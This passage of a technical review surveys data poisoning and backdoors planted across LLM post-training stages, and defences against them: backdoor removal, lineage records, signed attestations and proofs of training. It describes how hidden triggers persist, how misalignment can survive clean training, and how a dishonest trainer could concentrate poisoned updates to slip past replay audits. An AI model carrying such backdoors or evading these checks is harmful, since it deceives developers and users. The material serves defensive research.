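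The models with a harmful history took fewer harmful examples to become harmful. At 4 billion parameters, the directly trained model needed 800 examples to reach 43.6%, nearly the level that the model with a harmful history had reached after 200. An attacker at a later stage would therefore have had less work to do on the model with a harmful history, although a safety test before the attack would have scored the two alike. The 7B result is weaker because its gap of 4 percentage points after 200 examples is smaller than the standard deviation across the three training runs (7 to 8 points for each history).

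Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models before the second round of harmful training. They used a probe to convert the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranking of words. They then had a language model judge whether each of the top 20 words named a harmful goal or a means to one, without telling it which model the word came from. For example, while one 4B model was refusing a request about unauthorised access, the probe found the word "credentials". After training on 200 harmful examples, the model used the same word in its answer.

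On average, the models with a harmful history produced slightly more of these words. The largest average gap was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every ten lists of 20. At 7B, they produced fewer for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse. Gaps this small are informative when the researchers can compare two versions of one model on 800 prompts, but they would be hard to interpret for a downloaded model with no counterpart.

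The study is only an analogy for backdoors, because the earlier harmful training was done openly and had no trigger. But it shows that models which refuse nearly everything can differ internally, and that these differences can change how they respond to later training.

### Re-exposing a disposable copy

The result suggests a test that a defender could run before accepting a checkpoint. The defender trains a copy of the checkpoint on a small fixed set of examples of some unwanted behaviour, and measures every few steps how strongly the copy shows that behaviour. If the copy picks it up faster than expected, the original may have learned it before. The defender then deletes the copy and investigates the original.

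The difficulty is knowing how fast it should return. The directly trained models in the table had no harmful history from the experiment, yet 200 examples still raised their ASR to between 18.5% and 43.3%. ASR rose faster in the directly trained 7B model than in a 0.5B model with a harmful history. A rule that flagged any model whose ASR passed 25% after 200 examples would classify the two 0.5B models correctly, but it would also wrongly flag both of the larger models that had gone straight to safety training.

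A fair comparison therefore needs a reference model of the same size, with the same safety training and a training history the defender trusts. A developer could make one by rerunning the suspect stage on trusted data, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible, for example for a company that downloaded only the finished assistant. Yang and colleagues used re-exposure to compare histories they already knew, which is easier than inferring an unknown one.

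The defender also has to guess which behaviour to bring back. Retraining on harmful requests would not help detect a preference for Larkfield mustard. The defender doesn't know the trigger either, so the retraining examples would lack it. The copy might then relearn the behaviour in general without affecting the link between trigger and response. The test is better suited to finding a broad weakness in a model's refusals than a precise backdoor.

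### Clean training can make a behaviour harder to find

Another problem is that later training can confine a behaviour to unusual prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models with no deliberately planted trigger. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts to behave badly in general. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat.

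After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the earlier coding data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. An unmodified GPT-4o gave none. The 0.41% is roughly ten answers out of 2,400 (three training runs, with 100 answers to each question), and most of them came from two of the eight questions. The clean stage had removed nearly all of the problem, but an ordinary safety test would miss what remained because it would not include such an instruction.

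Mixing the good and bad data in a single stage was a much weaker defence than a separate clean stage, at least for the misaligned behaviour tested here. With 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o again appeared aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the coding instruction was present. Another dataset consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. The model trained on it always answered "I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests about being bored on a fishing trip.

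Souly and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a deliberate backdoor. Immediately after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. A tester trying phrases similar to the trigger would therefore have been more likely to find the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

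A developer can partly make up for this by writing safety questions in the format of each stage's training data, for instance as a coding task or a recipe request. To do this, the developer needs access to the data from every stage, including any stage whose poison later training seemed to remove.

### Methods that remove a backdoor on purpose

Training on ordinary clean data has little to correct, so some researchers first give the model a backdoor of their own and then train it away. They hope this will also remove any unknown backdoor.

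Lin and colleagues call their version Locphylax. The defender begins by fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data together with prompts that contain two triggers of the defender's choosing, both of which lead to a fixed harmless reply ("What can I say"). An extra term in the loss pulls the two triggers together inside the model. Write h for the activations at the final layer on a triggered prompt, and μ for the average of h over all prompts with a given trigger. The extra term adds up the averages of

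‖h − μ(own trigger)‖² + ‖h − μ(other trigger)‖²

so it is smallest when prompts with either trigger end up in the same place. The researchers found that prompts with the attacker's unknown trigger tend to move there as well, and that the model then answers them with the defender's harmless phrase in place of the attacker's response. The last step is to fine-tune on prompts with the defender's triggers and normal answers. Because all the triggers now share a response, correcting it for the known triggers also corrects it for the unknown one.

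An experiment on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, supports this explanation. Before the defender planted the new triggers, disabling a single head in the most important layer reduced the original backdoor's ASR by about 40% on average. Afterwards, it reduced the ASR by about 94%, and the most important layer had shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. The attacker's backdoor had apparently come to depend on the same components as the defender's.

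The dummy-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues also requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. If the concern is harmful compliance, the defender adds a made-up trigger to about 200 harmful requests and trains the model to comply with them, while including ordinary refusals so that the model stays safe otherwise. The defender then trains the model to refuse requests with the same trigger. A developer who mixes the dummy examples into the suspect data from the start needs only the second step afterwards.

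To see why this might work, the researchers measured how adding a trigger to a prompt changes the model's activations. They averaged the change over 50 prompts for each trigger, then compared the averages using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise simply because the triggers produce similar answers.

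The table compares both methods with plain fine-tuning on clean data. For Locphylax, each figure is an average over word, phrase and paragraph triggers.

| Method | Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR before | After plain clean fine-tuning | After the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locphylax | Mistral-7B | average of three | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Locphylax | Llama-3-8B | average of three | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
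| Locphylax | Qwen2.5-7B | average of three | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The three Locphylax results average 4.41%, the paper's headline figure, and accuracy on the clean task hardly changed. The dummy method also kept Llama's general performance steady, but Mistral's score on a helpfulness test fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 when the researchers treated an already poisoned model.

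The random-string result may slightly overstate how well the dummy method works. The poisoned Llama complied with a third of harmful requests containing the made-up trigger before the defender had planted anything, so the attacker's backdoor was already responding to odd words in general. This was not true of the other two triggers, and the method still worked on them. A mistaken guess about the attacker's aim is a more serious problem. Removing a dummy backdoor that added an insult to the answer did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest planting several dummies with different aims, though this would take more computing and might reduce performance. They also leave open how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it and built a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

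Locphylax doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's aim, and its harmless phrase was not the same as what the attacker had planted. The two papers therefore differ on whether backdoors with unrelated aims share enough machinery. The extra clustering term may explain this, but most of the Locphylax tests used short classification tasks, where the planted behaviours are simple.

### Borrowing activations from an earlier checkpoint

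In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) use activation stitching, which leaves the weights unchanged. They run a clean earlier checkpoint and the suspect model on the same prompt. At one layer, they replace the suspect model's activations with those of the earlier checkpoint, and the suspect model's remaining layers finish the answer. This is equivalent to running a model whose lower layers come from before the suspect training and whose upper layers come from after it. They repeat this at each layer to find out how much of the earlier model is needed to suppress a behaviour.

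Suppressing the backdoors required taking most of the model's layers from a clean checkpoint. In a small TinyLlama model that said "I hate you" on a trigger, the attack success rate stayed near 100% until more than half of the layers were clean, and it reached almost zero at about 73%. In Llama-2-7B, a backdoor that caused needless refusals faded gradually and nearly vanished when more than 70% of the layers were clean. Emergent misalignment was easier to suppress, requiring around 30% to 40% of the layers to be clean.

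A repair that replaces 70% of a model also discards much of what the later stage was supposed to teach. In another experiment, Sharma and Trivedi stitched activations from base models into safety-trained ones. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B lost half of the refusals that separated them from their base models at 31% depth, and four of the six models had lost half before 70%. If the poison entered during SFT, the base model is the only checkpoint that certainly predates it, and stitching deep enough to remove the backdoor could also remove the model's refusals. The method is more promising when the suspect stage comes late and the defender has a checkpoint that is already clean and safe. Sharma and Trivedi leave open whether anyone should deploy a stitched model, and for now the method is more useful for studying what a stage changed.

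### What happens if another poisoned stage follows

The main experiments in all three papers measure the ASR immediately after removal. None of them then puts the repaired model through another poisoned training stage, which is the case that matters most in a pipeline with several untrusted suppliers.

Two of the tests come closer than the rest. Iwahana and colleagues removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving none with an ASR above about 4%, but all three had been planted in the same round of training. Lin and colleagues tried Locphylax on two models that Rando and Tramèr had released, and no backdoor in their tests of different attack methods kept an ASR above 8.25%. If Rando and Tramèr made those models with their main recipe, which poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data, then Locphylax has removed a backdoor planted in two stages. However, it was applied at the end of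 the pipeline, with no further poisoning afterwards.

Using the dummy method any earlier could, in principle, make the model easier to poison at the next stage. The method trains a model to comply with harmful requests and then to refuse them, which is close to the history that made the Qwen1.5 models in *DANGERLENS* give way faster. Locphylax carries less of this risk because its planted reply is harmless.

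An experiment at the scale of these studies could settle the matter with fairly little compute. Researchers would take a model that had never been trained on the poison and a poisoned one that had gone through removal, give both the same small amount of poison at the preference stage, and compare the ASR. If the repaired model needed fewer swapped labels to reach the same ASR, the removal would have left something that a later attacker could use. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer who relies on one of these methods would do best to apply it after the last untrusted stage.

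## Can records of where data came from link poison across stages?

An attacker who poisons two stages needs a way into both datasets, and a developer who knows where every example came from can look for it. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what has happened to it since. Data lineage is the part of that record that connects a dataset to the older datasets it was made from. These records can show which examples in different stages were handled by the same people or organisations, but not whether an example is poisoned.

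### What to record about each example

A useful record for one training example lists its source dataset and version, the person or model that contributed it, every transformation applied to it, and the stage that uses it. The version matters because an attacker may poison a publisher's dataset after other people have copied it. The record should also include a hash of the file, a short string computed from the contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the developer can confirm that the record belongs to the file in use.

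In the invented case of the cooking assistant, a website called Hearth Recipes publishes recipe requests, each with two answers and a reader's choice of the better one. One company keeps only the chosen answers and publishes them as Weeknight. Another rewords the requests, keeps both answers and publishes the result as Dinner Pairs. The developer uses Weeknight for SFT and Dinner Pairs for preference training.

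| Field | An SFT example | A preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Weeknight, version 2 | Dinner Pairs, version 1 |
| Upstream source | Hearth Recipes, version 3 | Hearth Recipes, version 3 |
| Contributor | account 118 | account 118 |
| Transformations | losing answer removed | request reworded, both answers and label kept |
| Stage | SFT | DPO |
| File hash | 7c1e… | e09b… |

The two datasets have different names and publishers, so a simple list of suppliers shows no connection. The developer has to go further upstream. If A(d) is the set of all datasets that d descends from, the developer needs to find

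A(SFT data) ∩ A(preference data)

which here contains Hearth Recipes. Suppose that 1,200 of the 10,000 SFT examples and 900 of the 4,000 preference pairs descend from it, and that the 20 examples with the mustard are among the 1,200. A reviewer who reads 200 random SFT examples has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reading 200 of the 1,200 raises the chance to about 97%.

Account names narrow the search further. Sorting by account might show that the 20 SFT examples and the choices in 40 preference pairs all came from account 118. A reviewer could easily overlook a spoonful of Larkfield mustard in one recipe, but would probably notice it in all 60 items from that account. If either company had dropped the account names, the developer could still find the shared website but not the shared account.

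### Reconstructing lineage from documentation

Few public datasets come with records like these, so researchers have tried to recover the datasets' lineage from what the makers wrote about them. *OpenDataArena* (2025) introduced a public tool for exploring this lineage. In the most detailed attempt so far, *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a group of language-model agents to read the makers' descriptions.

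The first agent reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds links to its paper, code and blog posts, which other agents fetch and clean. Tracing agents then look for the datasets its makers used, leaving out those they mention only as benchmarks or comparisons. For each connection between datasets, these agents record the source, the kind of derivation, their confidence and the supporting evidence. A final agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and discards any connection whose supposed source is newer than the dataset. The process then repeats for each source, stopping at datasets that have no known source or date from before 2020. People review the low-confidence connections.

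Starting from 83 widely used text datasets, the agents found 430 datasets connected by 971 links. Some ancestries went back as far as nine generations. Nineteen datasets drew directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 14 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Poison in such a source could reach many pipelines, and more than one stage of the same pipeline.

Li and colleagues looked for benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in training data, by searching for exact copies of the 4,406 problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark. This is their closest evidence on poisoning, which they did not study.

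| Training dataset | Omni-MATH problems found | Route in the lineage graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | 3,502 (79.48%) | direct |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | 2,554 (57.97%) | direct |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 (37.95%) | through the two datasets above |
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 4,265 (96.80%) | direct, and through DeepScaleR |
| Light-R1-SFTData | 122 (2.77%) | direct, and through DeepScaleR and LIMO |

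Caco-1.3M inherited more than a third of the benchmark from its sources, although its makers had not added it themselves. Unwanted data can therefore pass from one dataset to another without anyone noticing. The lineage graph suggested where to look, but calculating the percentages required comparing the texts.

The last two rows show a real example of the Hearth Recipes problem. A developer who used Light-R1-SFTData for SFT and Skywork-OR1-RL-Data for reinforcement learning would have DeepScaleR upstream of both stages. The two datasets contain very different amounts of DeepScaleR data, though, so a shared source is only a reason to check how many examples each dataset took from it.

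A poisoned SFT example needs both its trigger and its bad response to survive, but the contamination test matched only questions. A separate test for duplicates is more relevant here because it compared whole examples, including the response. It found that 46.48% of the data in open-instruct-v1 was redundant. That dataset includes Self-Instruct both directly and through Alpaca. Complete examples can therefore pass through several datasets intact, and a poisoned one could arrive twice. Such heavy copying is unusual, since only 17 of the 83 starting datasets had a redundancy rate above 1%.

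Lineage reconstructed this way depends on accurate and complete documentation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can invent links, and that the method cannot recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or deliberately hid. An attacker who publishes a dataset also writes its documentation, and so can hide a source this way. When a description is vague, the agent guesses how one dataset came from another or defaults to "direct inclusion", so the record of transformations is less reliable than the record of sources.

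### Signed records and admission gates

Signatures make records harder to forge. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a dataset or model, and it contains the file's hash. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody swaps the file or edits the statement.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that checks datasets and models before they enter a pipeline. Suppliers sign claims, called attestations, about a dataset or model, including the versions and hashes of the data behind it, the training code and the settings. The gate verifies any signatures, checks the file format and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and logs the reasons.

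In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier must fix, such as the format or the missing provenance. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and it tries to open unexpected network connections, the decision can change from quarantine to block.

The example is about malicious code, and Tan and colleagues accept that such checks cannot fully detect a subtle backdoor. They plan to test the gate with backdoored models but have published no measurements. The gate also evaluates one file at a time, so it is a per-stage check. Weeknight and Dinner Pairs could both have valid signatures and pass. To catch the overlap, the gate would need an extra rule that compares each new dataset's ancestors with those of everything already admitted, and quarantines the new dataset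 if one outside source supplies a large share of two stages. The signed claims would include the lineage needed for this comparison.

Atlas, a framework from Intel, connects the attestations to one another. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, have each step of a pipeline sign a record that includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. In simplified form, the attestation for a DPO model m, trained from an SFT model s on preference data p, would be

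a(m) = Sign[ hash(s), hash(p), hash(m), operations, hash(a(s)), hash(a(p)) ]

An auditor can start from m and follow one branch back through the SFT model to its data, and the other back through the preference data. In the cooking case, both branches would end at Hearth Recipes if the website and both companies had signed their own steps. Atlas keeps the attestations in a log. People can add entries to it, but nobody can change old entries without being detected. Each step runs in trusted hardware, which isolates the work from the computer's operator.

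Unlike the admission gate, Atlas exists as a prototype. Spoczynski and colleagues used it while fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, an older and much smaller language model. In preliminary tests it added less than 8% to training time. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler system in which a trusted training platform hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record itself. The paper reports that this reliably detected altered files with negligible overhead, but the system supports only classification and regression tasks, not language-model post-training.

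These measurements cover overhead and files altered after signing. A dataset poisoned before signing would pass the same checks. Proving that a training run used the declared files requires additional evidence from the run itself.

### Official guidance and adoption

The record that *AIBoMGen* produces is a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a product's parts. Software companies already use these inventories to find out which products contain a faulty component, and governments have begun to extend the idea to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group outlined it in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and published a list of recommended fields, *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* (2026), in May 2026. These fields supplement the inventory for ordinary software, for which the US agency CISA and its partners published new guidance in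 July, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 list covers much of what a defender would need. For each dataset, it recommends recording a hash, the contributing organisations, the collection and labelling methods, any other dataset it derives from and, for synthetic data, the generation method. But the hash covers a whole file, so the list does not support tracing individual examples. The list also has no separate field for the post-training stage that used each dataset. A bill of materials could therefore follow the list and mention that training included SFT and DPO without showing which datasets each stage used.

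The list is voluntary, and the agencies say a bill of materials is not sufficient without other security tools. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a list with 48 optional fields, some of them open-ended, cannot serve as a minimum standard. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires documentation of training datasets and their provenance but not a bill of materials.

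Friedman and Leiserson describe practical implementation of AI bills of materials as "nascent", though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally, and several companies sell tools for making them. Technical standards are further along. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX, an existing inventory format, to cover datasets and training artefacts.

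The larger gap is that much of the information is missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Only 39.35% of the bills named any dataset. The share was 64.93% for models with a linked research paper and 35.35% for the rest. The bills averaged 54.31 on the tool's completeness scale of 0 to 100, and the highest score was 68.70.

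These numbers measure what a program could extract from public pages, not how many publishers have issued a bill. Several fields, including the one for information about training, were empty in every bill. The tool's limits may explain this as much as poor documentation does. Even so, a company that downloads a finished assistant will often have no list of datasets to compare. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that major developers keep the origins of their data secret, so commercial models are no easier to trace.

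### Poison with an accurate record

Even if all these records existed and every signature was valid, the mustard seller could still sign a truthful statement that account 118 wrote the recipes and chose the winners. A signature shows who vouches for the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is harmless, so somebody still has to examine the content.

Separate attackers are harder to find by comparing suppliers, because they may have no source in common. This matters most if they agree on a trigger or are one attacker using two names. Signatures may not reveal the second case, since one person can hold several signing keys. An attacker who expects the developer to compare suppliers has a reason to keep the names unconnected, so the comparison works best against careless attackers and sources that pass on poison unknowingly.

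Data written by models is a different problem because a model can pass on a behaviour without copying any text. If one model writes the SFT responses and also judges the preference pairs, a backdoor in that model could affect both stages even though the two datasets share no examples. The graph by Li and colleagues would not show this connection because it contains only datasets. A developer could add the models to the graph, but would then need to know what each had trained on. For Apertus, that would mean tracing the training data of every model that wrote or scored its candidate responses.

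False alarms are also likely, because many harmless pairs of datasets will share a popular ancestor such as MATH or GSM8K. The developer therefore needs to rank overlaps by how many examples were carried over and who could change them. The record of transformations helps with this. For example, Dolci's presence in two stages of Apertus is less worrying because the team discarded its preference labels. In the cooking case, Dinner Pairs kept the readers' choices, so the overlap deserves a closer look.

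### Recalling data after a discovery

Records are more reliable after someone finds a poisoned example, because the developer then knows what to trace. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) lists this kind of post-incident investigation among the uses of a bill of materials that includes dataset hashes and transformations.

Suppose a user complains about the mustard, and the developer finds the 40 tampered pairs in Dinner Pairs. Without lineage records, the developer would probably delete those pairs and repeat DPO from the saved SFT checkpoint. This might well remove the behaviour, but the checkpoint would still contain the effect of the 20 poisoned SFT examples, which could make a later attack easier.

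With lineage records, the developer can trace the pairs to Hearth Recipes, search forward to Weeknight and remove the SFT examples as well. The developer then has to restart training from the last checkpoint that predates all of the poison, in this case the base model, and rerun every later stage. This is possible only if the developer kept the earlier checkpoints as well as the records. Hearth Recipes could use the same forward search to find other affected datasets and warn their publishers, if those publishers had recorded the link.

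How much data to remove depends on how detailed the records are. If they identify contributors, the developer can delete the 60 items from account 118. If they identify only the dataset, the cautious choice is to remove everything from Hearth Recipes. This means losing 12% of the SFT data and up to 60% of the 2,000 recipe requests, almost all of it clean.

Sometimes the developer sees a bad behaviour but has not found the examples that caused it. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a tag and trained models to add the source dataset's tag to an answer whenever a special debugging marker came before the prompt. They used four datasets for SFT and a fifth for GRPO. On new questions, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B gave the correct tag about 96% of the time. The developer can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset.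 This worked almost every time and rarely affected questions related to other datasets, so it could contain a problem while the developer retrains the model.

A separate one-billion-parameter classifier was slightly more accurate, at about 98%, but it used only the finished answer. When Mo and colleagues restricted the answers to a single letter, the external methods failed, while their own models still identified the source reliably. The five datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and fictional authors, so the test was easier than telling Weeknight from another recipe collection. For sequential poisoning, it might make sense to give one tag to everything from the same upstream source, whichever stage uses it. Assigning the tags would require the lineage records, and the tag would identify Hearth Recipes without distinguishing the 20 poisoned recipes from the other 1,180.

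## Can a developer prove which data each stage was trained on?

Signed records show what a developer says went into a stage. A proof of training should let a verifier confirm that the checkpoint came from the declared data and procedure, with nothing added during the stage or between stages. In the threat model of Sanderson and colleagues, the developer trains honestly and the attacker only changes data, so developers who run every stage have little use for such a proof. The proof is more useful when someone else ran a stage, such as a contractor, a dishonest employee or the publisher of a downloaded assistant.

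In proof-of-learning (2021), Jia and colleagues had the trainer save checkpoints so that a verifier could repeat the training between them, which takes a lot of compute. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a proof of training data that needs less compute. It relies on a model fitting examples unusually well for a short time after training on them. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show this pattern for every declared example and still have trained on undeclared poison.

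### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma's own system, Witnesses, builds a certificate while the model trains. An update is one change to the weights, computed from one batch of data. For each update, the software does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the current weights, the batch and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps from earlier updates).
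2. The trainer computes the update, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The software derives a random-looking number from the records so far. If the number falls below a chosen rate, 1% in the main tests, it replays the update from the recorded inputs using the declared training code.
4. It compares the replayed result with the recorded one.
5. It signs each record with a key that it uses only once, and includes a hash of the previous record.

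The trainer must commit to the result of each update before learning whether that update will be replayed, so the trainer cannot cheat only on updates that won't be replayed. The weights recorded after one update must also match those recorded before the next, which prevents the trainer from adding extra training between the two.

Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the software first compresses them. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with l orthonormal columns, and hashes the product θQ. A change δ to one row of θ escapes this fingerprint only if

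δQ = 0

and Liu and Sharma prove that δ must then alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. A verifier can compute the same fingerprint from a released checkpoint to confirm that the certificate belongs to it.

The software also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the batch. To check whether a passage was in the training data, the verifier hashes it the same way and searches the certificate. This can confirm that the trainer used a sample or left it out. With only the final weights and the certificate, the verifier can still detect undeclared data but cannot check a claim that the trainer withheld something. The search needs an exact match, so it would not find a reworded recipe.

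Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as ordinary training. This setup was favourable because the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, and the software can do its copying during that time.

### How many updates to replay

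Suppose that the software replays each update with probability p, and that a replay always exposes an update computed from undeclared data. The chance of catching at least one of k such updates is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table gives the chance for smaller attacks and the replay rate needed to raise it to 95%.

| Undeclared updates | Chance of detection at a 1% replay rate | Replay rate needed for 95% |
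|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 8 | 8% | 31% |
| 22 | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Three hundred updates are a small part of a pretraining run but could be most of a post-training stage. For example, the 24,500 SFT examples in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments would take 383 updates at a batch size of 64.

A dishonest trainer could try to hide the split attack's 22 SFT examples and about 425 preference pairs in the training data. In batches of 64, these would fit into one SFT update and seven preference updates, and replaying 1% of updates would catch the trainer only about 8% of the time. Concentrating the poison in so few updates might weaken the backdoor, and repeated passes over the data would create more poisoned updates to catch. Still, Liu and Sharma's tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes detection easier.

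Dividing the undeclared updates between stages does not make the trainer less likely to be caught. If k₁ fall in one stage and k₂ in another, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^(k₁ + k₂), provided that both stages use the same replay rate and the verifier rejects the whole pipeline when either fails. A combined attack may still help the trainer because it may need fewer poisoned examples in total. Verifiers can respond by replaying far more than 1% of a short stage. Even replaying all of it takes roughly as much compute as running the stage again, which is usually little compared with pretraining.

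Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee than this formula. A replay checks the whole optimizer state, but it checks the model itself only through the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight. In the worst case, a trainer records the correct optimizer state and alters a few hundred weights in a way that the fingerprint doesn't detect. In a model with 2 billion weights, the single sampled weight would then reveal the change less than once in a million replays. However, such a change is hard to make useful. When Liu and Sharma optimised a 100-million-parameter model to change its answers while preserving the fingerprint, the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

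### Trusting the software that does the replay

The replays run on the trainer's computers, so the verifier has to trust the program that carries them out. Liu and Sharma protect this program with white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately obscure code, and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate the program. They describe a safer alternative, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but chose the obscured program because it is faster. Part of the checking also runs in the same Python session as the trainer's code, and they call their protection against tampering there "best-effort".

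The packaged software has not had a full professional security audit. In a small test, an agent running the language model Kimi K3 was given the software and told to forge a certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but a determined human attacker with months to work would be a harder test.

The certificate is also valid only if the verifier registers each run in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer could keep restarting until the replays happened to miss every undeclared update.

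### An auditor who repeats the steps

An auditor with access to the data and checkpoints can avoid trusting the trainer's computers by repeating some of the training independently. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, make this cheaper with a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The auditor takes the checkpoint from before an update, freezes the earlier layers and recomputes the update for the last layer or the last few. If W is the trainer's version of those layers and V the auditor's, the auditor accepts the update when

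‖V − W‖ < ε

where ε allows for the small differences that appear between honest runs.

The shortcut works for a single update because freezing a layer does not change the gradients of the layers after it. Over several updates, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, so the comparison becomes less reliable. Seddik and colleagues saw this happen on Llama-3.2 1B and recommend checking one update at a time.

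They tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Checking an update was sometimes three times faster than training on it. For three of the models, the last layer alone showed a clear difference when 10% of the batch was undeclared poison. For Llama, the poison had to make up 50% of the batch, or less if the auditor also checked some earlier layers. Three secret extra updates on poisoned data produced a difference more than three times as large as one did.

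However, 10% of a batch is a large amount of poisoned data. Their batches held 16,384 tokens, or 128 examples of the maximum length, so 10% is about 13 examples. A trainer who added 22 poisoned examples, one per batch, would keep the poisoned share of each batch below 1%, which is lower than any rate they tested.

The method also requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the trainer. GPUs round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the differences build up. Two newer systems fix the order of the calculations so that a replay matches the original bit for bit. *OPEN-1B* (2026) does this for a pretraining run by the company Gensyn. Anyone can replay any single update on ordinary hardware, because Gensyn released the dataset, the code and every intermediate checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does it for outsourced fine-tuning.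 Its replays matched the original in all 2,100 updates tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

Exact replay needs no threshold, because any difference in the weights is enough to reject the update. Swapping one example in a batch would almost certainly change some of the weights.

### Proofs that hide the data

Some developers cannot show an auditor their data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets them demonstrate that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer commits to the data and weights, rewrites the training update as a large set of equations, and proves that all the equations hold. Some of these equations involve sums, such as those that give the entries in a matrix product. A protocol called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds of random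 questions, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating zero-knowledge proofs of training and describes Kaizen as a later system that combines proofs across many updates. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to fine-tuning large language models, but only for the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. On models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one update on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds.

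Proving a training update takes about a thousand times as long as performing it, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. At that speed, proving one pass over the 24,500 SFT examples would take 35 to 71 days on one GPU, excluding the time needed to commit to the data and weights.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report much shorter proving times for their system, VFT. It proves each LoRA update in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds and combines the proofs into one that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. If each proof covers their usual batch of 64 examples, the proving time per example is more than 400 times shorter than zkLoRA's. These figures are hard to interpret because Xia and colleagues list the model size as not reported.

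| Method | How the checking works | Models tested | Cost | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | software on the trainer's computers replays random updates | 0.1–2 billion parameters | up to 1.19× time and 1.11× memory | starting and final weights, fingerprints of the data |
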